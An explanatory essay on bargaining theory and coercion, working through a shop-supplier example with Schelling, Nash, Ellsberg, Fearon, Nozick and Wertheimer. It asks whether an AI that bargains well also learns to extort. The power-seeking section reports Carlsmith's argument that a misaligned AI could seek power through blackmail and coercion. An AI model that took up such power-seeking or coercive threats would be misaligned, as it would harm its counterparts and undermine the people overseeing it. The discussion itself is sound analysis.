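# Threats and Coercion in Bargaining, and Whether an AI That Negotiates Well Must Also Coerce Well

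## What bargaining, threats and power-seeking are

Bargaining is the process by which parties who would all gain from an agreement try to settle its terms. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, unions and employers over wages, and governments over tariffs and borders. In each case, as Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, the parties have a common interest in co-operating but conflicting interests over exactly how. Coercion, in the broadest sense, means getting someone to comply through threats or force. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. A union that talks of a strike, or a government that moves troops before a conference, could be bargaining or coercing, and economists, philosophers and judges draw the line in different places.

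This matters for AI because people have begun to let AI systems negotiate for them. A negotiator can improve its share by finding a better deal for both sides, or by making refusal more painful for the other side. The second method is a way of gaining power over people.

### A shop and a supplier

Suppose a shop, A, and a supplier, B, can make a deal worth 10 in total (in thousands of pounds, say). Without a deal, each gets 0. The shop can also hurt the supplier, which would cost the supplier 5 and the shop 1.

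| What happens | Shop (A) | Supplier (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Deal, split evenly | 5 | 5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| No deal, and A harms B | −1 | −5 |

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Here it covers every split that leaves each side with more than 0. The shop could take 9 and leave the supplier 1, or the reverse, and both would still do better than by walking away. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) why this makes the outcome so hard to predict. At any point in the range, at least one side would have settled for less and the other knows it, so there is "no resting place."

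The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement, in this case 0 and 0. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation for good and dealing elsewhere. Here neither firm has anyone else to deal with. If a second shop offered the supplier terms worth 3, the supplier would have an outside option of 3 and would turn down anything less from A. Muthoo distinguishes this from an inside option, which is what a party gets while the talks continue. For example, a woman selling her house may have a fixed offer from another buyer as her outside option, while her inside option is the use of the house until she sells.

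Where in the range will the two firms settle? A simple answer is the equal-gains rule: each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal adds. Write S for the total value of the deal and d for each side's disagreement payoff, and the rule is

A's share = d(A) + ½ × [S − d(A) − d(B)]

and likewise for B. With S = 10 and both disagreement payoffs at 0, each side gets 5. That is the split to expect when neither side threatens the other and nothing else separates them.

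The rule is easier to see when the disagreement payoffs are not zero. In one of Muthoo's examples, a seller values her house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, so a sale creates £20,000 to share. If the talks collapse because the housing market picks up, she will gain £3,000 by selling to someone else and he will gain £7,000 by buying another house. Their deal therefore adds only £10,000 to what they would gain without it. Splitting that equally leads to a price of £58,000, at which she gains £8,000 and he gains £12,000. He gains more because his disagreement payoff is higher.

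The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the rule its classic justification. He set the value of no co-operation at zero for both parties and laid down three conditions on a reasonable outcome:

- No other available deal would be better for both.
- If the situation is symmetrical, both gain equally.
- Striking out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome unchanged.

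The only outcome that meets all three is the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. For the shop and the supplier, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while 6 and 4 give 24, and 8 and 2 give 16. When the parties can pay each other in money, and each values an extra pound about as much as the last, Nash's solution gives them equal profits.

In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) cites a second justification for the even split, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, and adds his own. In his model, each player chooses how tough to be, more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down, and the only equilibrium is an even split. If one player fears risk more than the other, that player gets less.

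The 5/5 split is a reference point, but a poor forecast of what real firms will do. Muthoo expects a buyer who desperately needs a house to pay close to his limit if the seller can wait. Nash assumed that the two bargainers were equally skilled and considered only cases in which neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The shop violates the second assumption because it can reduce the supplier's payoff by 5 without the supplier's consent. If the supplier comes to expect that harm after refusing, its disagreement payoff falls below 0 and the split moves in the shop's favour.

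### Commitments, threats, warnings and promises

A commitment is a visible step that prevents someone from giving way later or penalises them for doing so. In Schelling's example, a man values a house at $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Paying more than $16,000 would now leave him worse off than not buying the house. The seller can see this, and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

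The shop could do the same by signing a contract under which it forfeits 8 if it ever accepts a share below 8. It would then lose money by accepting any such share, so the supplier must choose between 2 and 0. A forfeit of 4 would do much less, because the shop would still gain from any share above 4. Muthoo calls these weaker commitments partial, and finds that they help a bargainer more when the penalty for backing down is larger. Commitments are also dangerous, because if the supplier has meanwhile bound itself to take no less than 6, the two demands add up to more than 10 and the firms lose a deal worth 10.

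So far the shop has only refused to trade. A threat is a declared intention to harm the other side if it does not comply, where carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. "Leave me 8, or I will do the thing that costs you 5" is a threat because, once the supplier has refused, the shop gets 0 if it stops and −1 if it goes ahead, so it would rather stop. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes this as a general problem of credibility. If a threat is useful only for influencing the other side's choice, the threatener has no reason to carry it out after that choice, and the other side can foresee this. Commitments matter because they can give the shop a reason to carry out the threat.

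A warning can sound the same as a threat, but it states what the speaker would want to do anyway if the other side refused. The distinction comes from a footnote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) compares two things a landowner might say to a trespasser. A landowner who says he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would gladly do it, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. In the running example, if the harmful act earned the shop 1 instead of costing it 1, the same sentence would be a warning, and the supplier would have every reason to believe it.

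These terms classify statements by the speaker's incentives, not by their cruelty, so a warning can be much crueler than a threat. A threat also doesn't have to hurt its target more than the person making it. In the shop example, the supplier would lose 5 and the shop only 1, but Schelling thought a driver could get his way by threatening to ram his new car into another driver's old one, provided the other driver believed him.

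A promise is a declared intention to benefit the other side if it complies. The shop might promise to pay 30 days after delivery. Promises have a credibility problem too, because once the shop has the goods, it would be better off keeping the money. Schelling remarks that companies count the "right" to be sued among their legal privileges. This right helps them borrow, since nobody would lend to a firm that could not be held to its word.

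In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out a difference that explains much of the appeal of threats. Someone who makes a promise has to give something up when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat does so when it fails. If the supplier gives in, the shop gains its 8 and avoids the loss of 1 from carrying out the threat. Had it won the same concession with a promise, it would have had to hand something over. But the threat also contains a promise that the shop will leave the supplier alone if it complies. A supplier that expects to be harmed whatever it does has no reason to give in.

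### Enlarging the deal and dividing it

Schelling began his essay by limiting it to the "distributional" side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other. His example is two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. He set aside the "efficiency" side, where the parties look for changes that would profit both. For example, an insurance company may save money and please its client by paying cash for a damaged car instead of repairing it.

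In the running example, suppose the shop and the supplier discover that weekly deliveries would save storage costs and raise the value of their deal from 10 to 12. An even split then gives each of them 6. Now suppose instead that the deal stays at 10 and the shop talks the supplier down from 5 to 4. The shop again gets 6, so judging a negotiator only by the terms it gets doesn't show whether it made the deal more valuable or took more from the other side.

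The shop's threat is purely distributional. If it works, the firms still share 10. If it fails and the shop carries it out, their combined payoff is −6, compared with 0 if they had simply failed to agree.

Real negotiations mix the two. Nash worked through a case in which Bill and Jack barter small belongings without money. In his solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Most of the trade is efficient. The pen, for example, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. But the ball goes to Jack even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Had Bill kept it, their combined gain would have been 18 instead of 17, with Bill getting 14 of the 18. Giving Jack the ball slightly reduces the total, but it compensates him for a trade that already favours Bill heavily.

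### Power-seeking and leverage

Writers on AI risk use "power" in a wide sense. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith uses it to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, including money, computing power, infrastructure and social influence. Power-seeking is the active effort to gain and keep such things. Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system seeks power in ways its designers did not intend, because something is wrong with its objectives. He expects this because power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans ahead and understands its surroundings will, other things equal, have a reason to get more of it. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites several authors whose worries about catastrophe rest on it.

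For negotiation, power-seeking can be defined more narrowly as acquiring resources, positions or dependence that let an agent get its way over others' resistance. Leverage, the ability to change what the other side gets if it refuses, connects power-seeking to bargaining. The shop has leverage if it has a means of harming the supplier or is the supplier's only customer. If the shop buys the rival that had offered the supplier terms worth 3, the supplier's fallback drops to 0, even though the shop has threatened nobody. Carlsmith describes a somewhat similar experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to lock up ramps that were of little direct use to them, because the seekers could use the ramps to get past their defences. The simulated world was very simple, and Carlsmith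 is unsure how much planning to read into the agents' behaviour.

An AI system could also acquire power by bargaining. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion, including blackmail, as ways a misaligned system might get people to work for it. He adds that such a system might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. The money the system earns from good bargains can buy leverage, which improves its position in the next bargain.

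An agent with leverage may still choose not to use it. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had left the argument from instrumental convergence too vague. For an agent to seek power, doing so has to be better than its best alternative, all things considered, and not just useful for some part of what it wants. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it. She will weigh how content she is with her job, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears arrest. An AI system acting for the shop could likewise recognize that it could make the threat and decide not to.

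### Two open questions

The first question is where hard bargaining becomes coercion. Hard bargaining means pressing for the largest share by means that people regard as legitimate. Payoffs of −1 and −5 could result from the shop cancelling a side contract that suits both firms, or from it paying someone to wreck the supplier's van. Most people would judge these acts differently, for reasons the payoffs don't capture. The judgment depends largely on the baseline, the situation we compare a proposal with to decide whether it makes someone better or worse off. It is far from obvious what the baseline should be for a contract that the shop was always free to end.

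The second question is whether skill at bargaining implies skill at coercion. To get 8, the shop's negotiator has to judge how little the supplier would accept and then convince it that the shop will not accept less. Someone who can do this when threatening to refuse a trade can perhaps also do it when threatening harm. If so, a developer who trains an AI system to win good terms for its users also unintentionally teaches it much of how to extort.

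## The view that threats are an ordinary part of bargaining

Schelling thought that haggling over a house and threatening a war belonged to the same subject. He came up with the idea of commitment as a graduate student, then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he continually saw examples of commitment there. He later applied the idea to strikes, price wars, blackmail, nuclear deterrence and the disciplining of children.

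Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated most conflicts as bargaining, because what one side can get depends heavily on what the other decides to do, and because even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome. A strike that ruins the employer does the union no good, and the union may do best if it never has to strike. The theory does not apply when the parties have no quarrel, or when they have no common interest, as in a war of extermination. He thought it could equally well be called a theory of "precarious partnership" or of "incomplete antagonism."

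### Tying one's own hands

The house buyer who bets $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 is the simplest example of the method. Before the bet, he could only say that he would stop at $16,000, and the seller had little reason to believe him, knowing that the house was worth $20,000 to the buyer. Schelling's solution is to make the claim true, since a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one.

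The third party collects nothing on the bet if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel it and threaten to sell at that price if he declines. Once he cancels, the buyer is free to pay more and the haggling starts again. The bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating. Schelling concluded that the power to commit depends a great deal on local institutions, including whether the courts enforce bets.

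Real negotiators rarely bet on their own firmness, but union leaders sometimes do something similar. Suppose a union plans to insist on a wage of $2 and expects the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its leaders tell the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who brings back much less must be incompetent. If the members believe this, the leaders can no longer settle for $1.60 without losing control of the union or losing their jobs. The employer now faces a strike threat that the leaders created but could not withdraw even if they wanted to.

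Schelling offered commitment only as a plausible purpose for the leaders' speeches. He admitted that an onlooker can seldom tell a calculated commitment from an instinctive or accidental one, so the leaders may simply be angry.

This kind of commitment depends on other people seeing whether the bargainer keeps it. A union that bargains with many employers can argue that conceding to one would weaken it with all the others, but an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot make that argument. Secret talks remove the advantage because outsiders cannot see who backed down. Basing a demand on a principle also helps. A union would struggle to explain why it must have exactly $2.07½ and could not accept $2.02¼, unless the figure follows from a rule such as profit-sharing or the cost of living.

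### The last clear chance

Schelling argued that the purpose of a commitment in bargaining is to leave the other side with what accident law calls the "last clear chance." Just before a collision, there is often a time when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. A driver who sees that another is going too fast to stop has to give way. The US Congress does much the same to a president when it attaches a provision to a bill at the very end of a session, so that he must accept the provision or lose the bill.

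In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gave a military example. Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Nationalist government on Taiwan, moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have evacuated it under fire. If the Communists attacked, the troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them. The Communists then had to decide whether to start that war.

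Slantchev uses a game to show the advantage of being unable to back down. Two sides each decide whether to escalate a crisis. A side gets 1 if it alone escalates, −1 if only the other does, 0 if neither does and −5 if both do. In the equilibrium he considers most realistic, each side escalates with probability 0.2 and has an expected payoff of −0.2. But if one side first destroys its own means of backing down, and the other sees it do so, the other must choose between yielding for −1 and escalating for −5. It yields, and the side that committed itself gets 1.

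### The shop's threat

A threat differs from the buyer's bet because it commits the threatener to a reaction rather than an action. Unlike the landowner's call to the police, this reaction is something the threatener doesn't want to carry out, either before the other side decides or after it refuses.

Suppose the shop now demands 7 of the 10, leaving the supplier 3. If the supplier refuses, the shop can either accept the ordinary even split or carry out the harm.

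| What happens | Shop (A) | Supplier (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier complies | 7 | 3 |
| Supplier refuses, shop gives way | 5 | 5 |
| Supplier refuses, shop does the harm | −1 | −5 |

After a refusal, the shop gets 5 if it gives way and −1 if it carries out the threat, so a supplier that can read the table will expect it to give way. To be believed, the shop needs to attach a penalty of more than 6, the difference between the two payoffs, to giving way. If it signs a contract that makes it forfeit 7 for giving way, doing so would leave it with −2, and carrying out the threat becomes the better choice. Schelling noticed that such a commitment really changes the threatener's incentives, so when he tells the other side about it, he is in effect giving a warning.

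Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, studied the same game in a lecture of 1959. The victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to punish or accept. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make such a threat plausible:

- Bind oneself irrevocably.
- Put up a forfeit.
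- Make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do.
- Appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as he thought Hitler was.

The last of these fits Schelling's remark that intelligence is not always an advantage in bargaining. Slantchev adds delegation, either to someone more willing to do the harm or to a machine that does it automatically. The machine makes the threat entirely believable, but it responds the same way to a false alarm as to a real refusal.

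Even a fully committed threat can fail. The shop may have misjudged what the supplier cares about, or the supplier may have bound itself first without the shop knowing. Let q be the probability that the supplier yields. The shop gets 7 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, compared with 5 if it never makes the threat at all. The threat therefore pays only if

7q − (1 − q) > 5, which means q > 0.75.

A threat that works two times in three would leave the shop worse off on average than an even split. Whether real threats are worth making therefore depends largely on how often they succeed.

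A shop with many suppliers can profit from punishing one of them. The punishment costs the shop 6, but if it leads four other suppliers to give up 2 each, the shop gains 8. Schelling pointed out that governments defend their threats to resist local aggression in the same way, by citing the value of being believed next time, since the territory itself may not be worth a war. He also suggested breaking a large threat into small ones. Few recipients of foreign aid will believe that a donor would end the whole programme over some misused money, but they may well believe that each misuse will cost them a small part of it, especially after the donor has made such a cut once or twice.

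### Deterrence and compellence

A deterrent threat, such as "Don't supply my competitor, or else," is meant to keep someone from starting something. A compellent threat is meant to make someone act or stop what they are already doing, as in "Cut your price, or else."

Deterrence and compellence differ mainly in who has to move first. Someone making a deterrent threat can set everything up and wait. Schelling compared this to burning the bridges behind oneself while facing an enemy. Making that enemy retreat is more like setting fire to the grass with the wind blowing towards him. Compellence therefore often means starting the punishment and continuing until the other side gives in. Schelling also observed that landlords find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force.

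Compellence also needs a deadline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American ambassador to the United Nations told the Soviets that he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this bad strategy, because the Soviets could have used the time to make their nuclear missiles in Cuba operational. The shop's demand for 7 also lacks a deadline. If the supplier replies that it is still studying the terms, it has neither complied nor refused, and the shop must decide when delay counts as refusal.

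Deterrent threats have the opposite problem, in that the other side can advance in steps too small to trigger them. Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the local forces, then a division to calm incidents on the border. It could eventually hold all of Berlin without having taken any step that was clearly an invasion. In his account, American troops in Western Europe helped to solve this problem. They were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but an attack large enough to overcome them would have left no doubt about Soviet intentions, and the United States could not have ignored their deaths.

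### Brinkmanship and critical risk

Some threats are too terrible to be believed, since opponents know that no government would calmly choose a nuclear war over a minor quarrel. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance," in which the threatener creates a real risk of disaster for both sides, which the other side can end by giving in.

His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is hard to believe. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive, because the danger has already begun and the person rocking it doesn't fully control the outcome. The ideal device for a government would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a world war each time, until the other side complies. He thought limited wars do something similar in practice. Neither side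 intends a general war, but both know that false alarms, misunderstandings and hurried decisions could start one.

This is brinkmanship. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests the edge of a cliff, whereas Schelling pictured a slope that gets steeper, on which nobody can be sure where they will start to slide. A person at the edge of a cliff can still decide whether to jump. Likewise, a government that merely says it might retaliate still controls that decision, and an opponent can guess what it will prefer when the time comes. The threat gains force only if events could make the government lose control of the decision.

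How much risk is enough? Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used the term "critical risk" for a point of indifference. He was studying whether Soviet leaders would launch a nuclear attack, and the critical risk was the probability of an American attack at which striking first and waiting would look equally good to them. The same reasoning applies to his blackmail game. The supplier gets 3 if it complies. If it refuses, it gets 5 when the shop gives way and −5 when the shop does the harm. With r as the probability of harm, refusing is worth 5 − 10r on average, so the supplier does better to comply once

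r > (5 − 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.2.

A one-in-five chance of punishment is enough to make the concession worthwhile. This critical risk rises with the size of the demand. If the shop asked for 9 and left the supplier 1, it would be 0.4. The critical risk falls as the punishment gets worse, which is why a small chance of nuclear war can be such a strong threat.

Schelling derived the same threshold in different notation and showed why a threatener may prefer to threaten a risk of punishment rather than certain punishment. For example, the shop might hand the dispute to an unpredictable manager. The shop loses less from a failed threat if the risk is smaller, but the risk must stay above the supplier's threshold.

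| Chance of harm after refusal | Supplier's average payoff from refusing | Shop's average payoff after a refusal | Chance of success the shop needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4.4 | None is enough: supplier should refuse |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| 100% | −5 | −1 | 75% |

With a 25 per cent risk, the shop comes out ahead even if the supplier yields less than half the time. This assumes that a bigger threat fails as often as a smaller one, which Schelling acknowledged is a special assumption. It holds if threats fail because a message gets lost, or because a few people cannot be deterred, like burglars who steal for fun. If people instead differ by degrees in how much they fear the punishment, a larger risk will persuade more of them.

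Each side may be unsure of the other's critical risk, meaning how much danger it will accept. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) includes this uncertainty in its model of a nuclear crisis. The model gives the idea of critical risk a firmer basis but conflicts at several points with earlier accounts, some of which had concluded that the more determined state would always win.

A larger worry is that the parties may be unable to keep the risk near the level they intended. In one of Schelling's illustrations, a country exposes its enemy and itself to a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each week. If the enemy holds out for a year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is about 41 per cent. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, modelled the Cuban missile crisis with figures based on historical accounts. They argue that both sides lost control over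 the risk, and that the probability of nuclear war peaked at 60 per cent. Nobody can check this estimate against what happened, since there was no war. But if it is even roughly right, the crisis, a standard example of successful brinkmanship, ended without nuclear war mostly by luck.

### When both sides commit

So far, the advantage has gone to whoever commits first, but both sides can try to be first. Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely binding. If people there bargain face to face, the first to say it wins. If they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author as soon as he signs it, both may sign before receiving the other's letter. Each is then bound to a demand that the other cannot meet, and they lose a sale that both wanted.

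Suppose the shop and the supplier can each secretly commit to taking no less than 7. If only one does, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If neither does, they get 5 each, and if both do, they get nothing. A firm should commit if it expects the other to stay flexible, but should stay flexible and accept 3 if it expects the other to commit. When neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.4. They then lose the deal 16 per cent of the time and average 4.2 each, less than the 5 each would get if neither could commit.

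Schelling recognised this danger and thought it would discourage some people from committing. He also noted that after a deadlock, both sides want a way out, and one can help the other find an excuse. An employer might argue that "productivity" has several meanings, so that the union can accept less without seeming to break its word. But each way out favours one side or the other, so they may fail to agree on one.

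Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) puts breakdown at the centre of its theory. Bargainers decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Because an attempt may not hold, trying is a reasonable gamble for each of them, even though both attempts sometimes hold at once. In a simplified version with the two firms, suppose an attempt to insist on 7 holds 30 per cent of the time and carries no penalty when it fails. A firm that tries gets 5.6 on average instead of 5 if the other stays flexible, and 4.55 instead of 4.4 if the other also tries. Trying is therefore the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, but 9 per cent of the time both attempts hold and the firms lose the deal.

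In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight at all. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 would be better for both than war.

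Fearon argued that states fail to settle within this range for two main reasons. They have private information about their strength and determination, and an incentive to exaggerate both. They may also be unable to convince each other that they will keep a deal once they would gain by breaking it. He gave less weight to a third possibility, that some disputed things cannot be divided.

Private information matters for the shop as well. A supplier that the harm would leave at −5 has good reason to claim that it would end up at only −1. If that claim were true, its critical risk would be one-third, so a 25 per cent risk that moves a supplier facing −5 would fail with one facing −1. Fearon's second reason is about promises. The supplier might give up 2 to be left alone, but the shop could come back next month with the same threat. In this case the talks fail because the shop can't bind itself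 firmly enough to leave the supplier in peace, whereas crossed letters cause a breakdown because both parties have bound themselves too firmly.

### The boundary between bargaining and coercion

The shop's demand for 7 is exactly what the equal-gains rule recommends if both firms expect the harm to follow a refusal. With disagreement payoffs of −1 and −5, the rule gives the shop

−1 + ½ × [10 − (−1) − (−5)] = 7.

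Now suppose the shop makes no threats but has another supplier who would give it terms worth 4 if the talks failed. The rule gives the shop 4 + ½ × (10 − 4), which is again 7. The formula produces the same split whether the supplier accepts 3 because it fears being hurt or because the shop can buy elsewhere.

Schelling accepted this kind of equivalence. He remarked that when friends negotiate, they back their demands with the possibility of cooperating less, just as a threat of "no sale" backs an ordinary commercial offer. A union that calls a costly strike over a few cents, a government that issues an ultimatum and a nuclear power that threatens retaliation face the same problems. Each must persuade the other side that it will do something it would rather not do, and each risks a deadlock that would hurt both. On this view, a negotiator who knows how to hold out for $16,000 already knows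 much of what extortion requires.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes what you want, from coercion, which makes someone give it to you. Brute force works when one side uses it and depends only on the other's strength, while coercion depends on what the victim wants and fears, and works best when the threat never has to be carried out. Early in his career, Genghis Khan used brute force when he exterminated defeated enemies so that they could never threaten him again. Later he marched captives ahead of his army, including women, children and elderly fathers, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. Schelling counted that as diplomacy, of a vicious kind. By the same distinction, a shop that threatens the supplier is still bargaining with it, whereas stealing the supplier's goods would be brute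 force.

Schelling called such bargaining dirty and extortionate, and observed that a kidnapping remains violent even if the victim comes home unharmed. In his essay on bargaining, he also discussed how someone might slip an "extortionate threat" into an otherwise legitimate negotiation. In talks about tariffs on cheese and cars, one government might threaten a purely punitive change to some other tariff. He took the distinction between legitimate and extortionate demands from ordinary speech, and nothing in his games defines it. He hoped that a theory of strategy would answer whether deterrent, disciplinary and extortionate threats differ logically.

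*Factors of extortion scenarios* partly objects to this view. It agrees that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since paying leaves both parties better off than if the threatener did the harm. But it holds that the two are otherwise different, partly because of what a deal signals to others. A supplier that pays to avoid harm may teach other firms that threats work on it, whereas selling its goods at a fair price only attracts more customers. That is a good practical reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns incentives and doesn't show whether the threatener had any right to threaten harm.

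## The view that coercion is a separate wrong

The bargaining formula gives the shop 7 whether the supplier fears the shop or the shop can buy elsewhere. Many philosophers and judges think that getting the 7 through fear is a separate wrong, and that people can identify where it begins.

For centuries, writers on coercion mostly had force in mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coercion*, Scott Anderson finds that Aquinas, Hobbes, Locke and Kant describe it in much the same way, as someone, usually a ruler, using the power to hurt or imprison people to make them obey. The modern debate began in 1969 with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion." Nozick focused on the victim and asked how a proposal must change someone's choices to coerce them.

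### Threats, offers and baselines

Nozick's answer was a list of conditions, each necessary and all together sufficient. Somewhat simplified, and with the two firms filled in, the shop coerces the supplier into accepting its terms when:

- The shop wants to keep the supplier from refusing.
- It tells the supplier something.
- What it says implies that it will respond to a refusal in a way that makes refusing less attractive than accepting.
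- The supplier believes it.
- The supplier does not refuse.
- Part of the supplier's reason is to make the shop's response less likely.

On this account, a threat that fails is not coercion. If the supplier refuses and the shop has the supplier's van wrecked, the shop has committed a crime but only attempted coercion. Anderson doubts that so much should depend on the outcome, since whether the victim gives in may depend only on her mood that day. Direct force is not coercion on this account either, so a shop that steals the goods has not coerced the supplier. This fits Schelling's distinction between coercion and brute force.

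The list does not yet separate a robbery from a sale, because a seller who says "pay, or I keep the goods" also attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing. Anderson notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber in an alley or from a drug company with a cure, so we need a baseline to tell the two apart.

Every conditional proposal has two halves, one for each answer the target might give. The proposal is a threat if the half the target would like less leaves her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. A robber's victim who keeps her wallet will get hurt, whereas people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who declines to pay a travel salesman will get no holiday, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the salesman has made an offer. A proposal that mixes a reward with a punishment, such as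 a bonus for accepting and a wrecked van for refusing, counts as a threat because only the worse half matters.

The shop makes a threat if it says "leave me 7, or I will do something that costs you 5", because refusing would take the supplier from 0 to −5. If the baseline is no deal, "leave me 7, or there is no deal" is an offer because refusing leaves the supplier at 0, and it remains an offer even if the shop asks for 9.

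Schelling's morally neutral definition of a threat depends on whether the speaker would want to carry it out, while Nozick's depends on what would happen to the target. A thug who would enjoy wrecking the van is only giving a warning in Schelling's sense, but is making a threat in Nozick's.

### The slave case

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events." But "expected" can mean either what we predict or what we are entitled to demand. The two usually coincide. For example, people predict that strangers won't rob them, and they also have a right not to be robbed.

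Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on whether it is compared with what would otherwise happen or with what morality requires. Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to spare him the usual beating if he does a particular thing for the owner. The slave would have been beaten anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off than predicted, and by that standard the owner has made an offer. By the moral standard the owner has made a threat, because nobody may beat the slave at all. Almost everyone would say that a slave who obeys to escape a beating is coerced, so prediction alone gives the wrong answer.

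Nozick let the target's preference decide whenever the two baselines differ. The slave would rather live in the world where nobody beats him, so the moral baseline applies. The same rule can select the predictive baseline. Suppose the shop has for years leaked rival suppliers' confidential bids to the supplier, and now says it will stop unless the supplier cuts its price. The supplier has no right to the bids but expects them and wants them, so under Nozick's rule the shop has made a threat.

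It is hard to see why the victim's wishes should settle what is normal, or why they should count only when the baselines diverge. Michael Gorr raised the second objection and proposed that preferences should decide every case. But an employee might prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and a householder might prefer free electricity. Threatening to dismiss the employee or disconnect the householder would then be coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepted at least one result of this kind. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee, Gorr would say that Smith is coercing Jones.

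Harry Frankfurt raised another objection to the predictive baseline. In his example, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) retells, a merchant raises his prices. His customers are now worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt therefore preferred what the handout calls a "subtraction baseline," which removes the proposer's own contribution. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods, so his higher price is still an offer. The slave would not be beaten if there were no owner, so the owner's proposal is a threat. This baseline gets both cases right without appealing to rights. It does less well when the proposer owes the target help. If a lifeguard demands money before swimming out, the baseline counts the demand as an offer, because the swimmer would drown without the lifeguard.

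### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), which Anderson treats as the standard account, keeps the moral baseline and adds a further requirement. Wertheimer worked largely from American court decisions and the common law behind them, on matters such as contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches. He concluded that a proposal coerces someone only if it passes two tests:

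- The proposer indicates that, if the target refuses, he will make the target worse off than the target ought to be. Usually this means that he proposes to violate the target's rights.
- The target has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The requirement of no reasonable choice excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial. If the shop threatens to scratch the supplier's van, the supplier could hardly use that threat to escape a ten-year contract. What counts as reasonable also depends on the demand. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing would still be reasonable if the demand were to commit murder.

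A threat can make complying the better choice without meeting this requirement. In the blackmail game of the previous section, a one-in-five chance of harm was enough to make the supplier better off giving up 2 of its 5. But the supplier may still have had a reasonable alternative if it could have gone to the police or absorbed the loss without much difficulty.

Wertheimer thought that several baselines could be useful, depending on the question. For example, one might ask whether a contract should bind the person who signed it, or whether someone deserves punishment for a crime committed under pressure, and the answers need not match.

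### Exploitation and rescue at sea

Many hard bargains involve no threat to anyone's rights and still seem wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000. If she buys it, both of them gain, though she would gain more from a sale at a fair price. Wertheimer held that the seller might still exploit her, because one can take unfair advantage of someone while leaving her better off than if they had never met.

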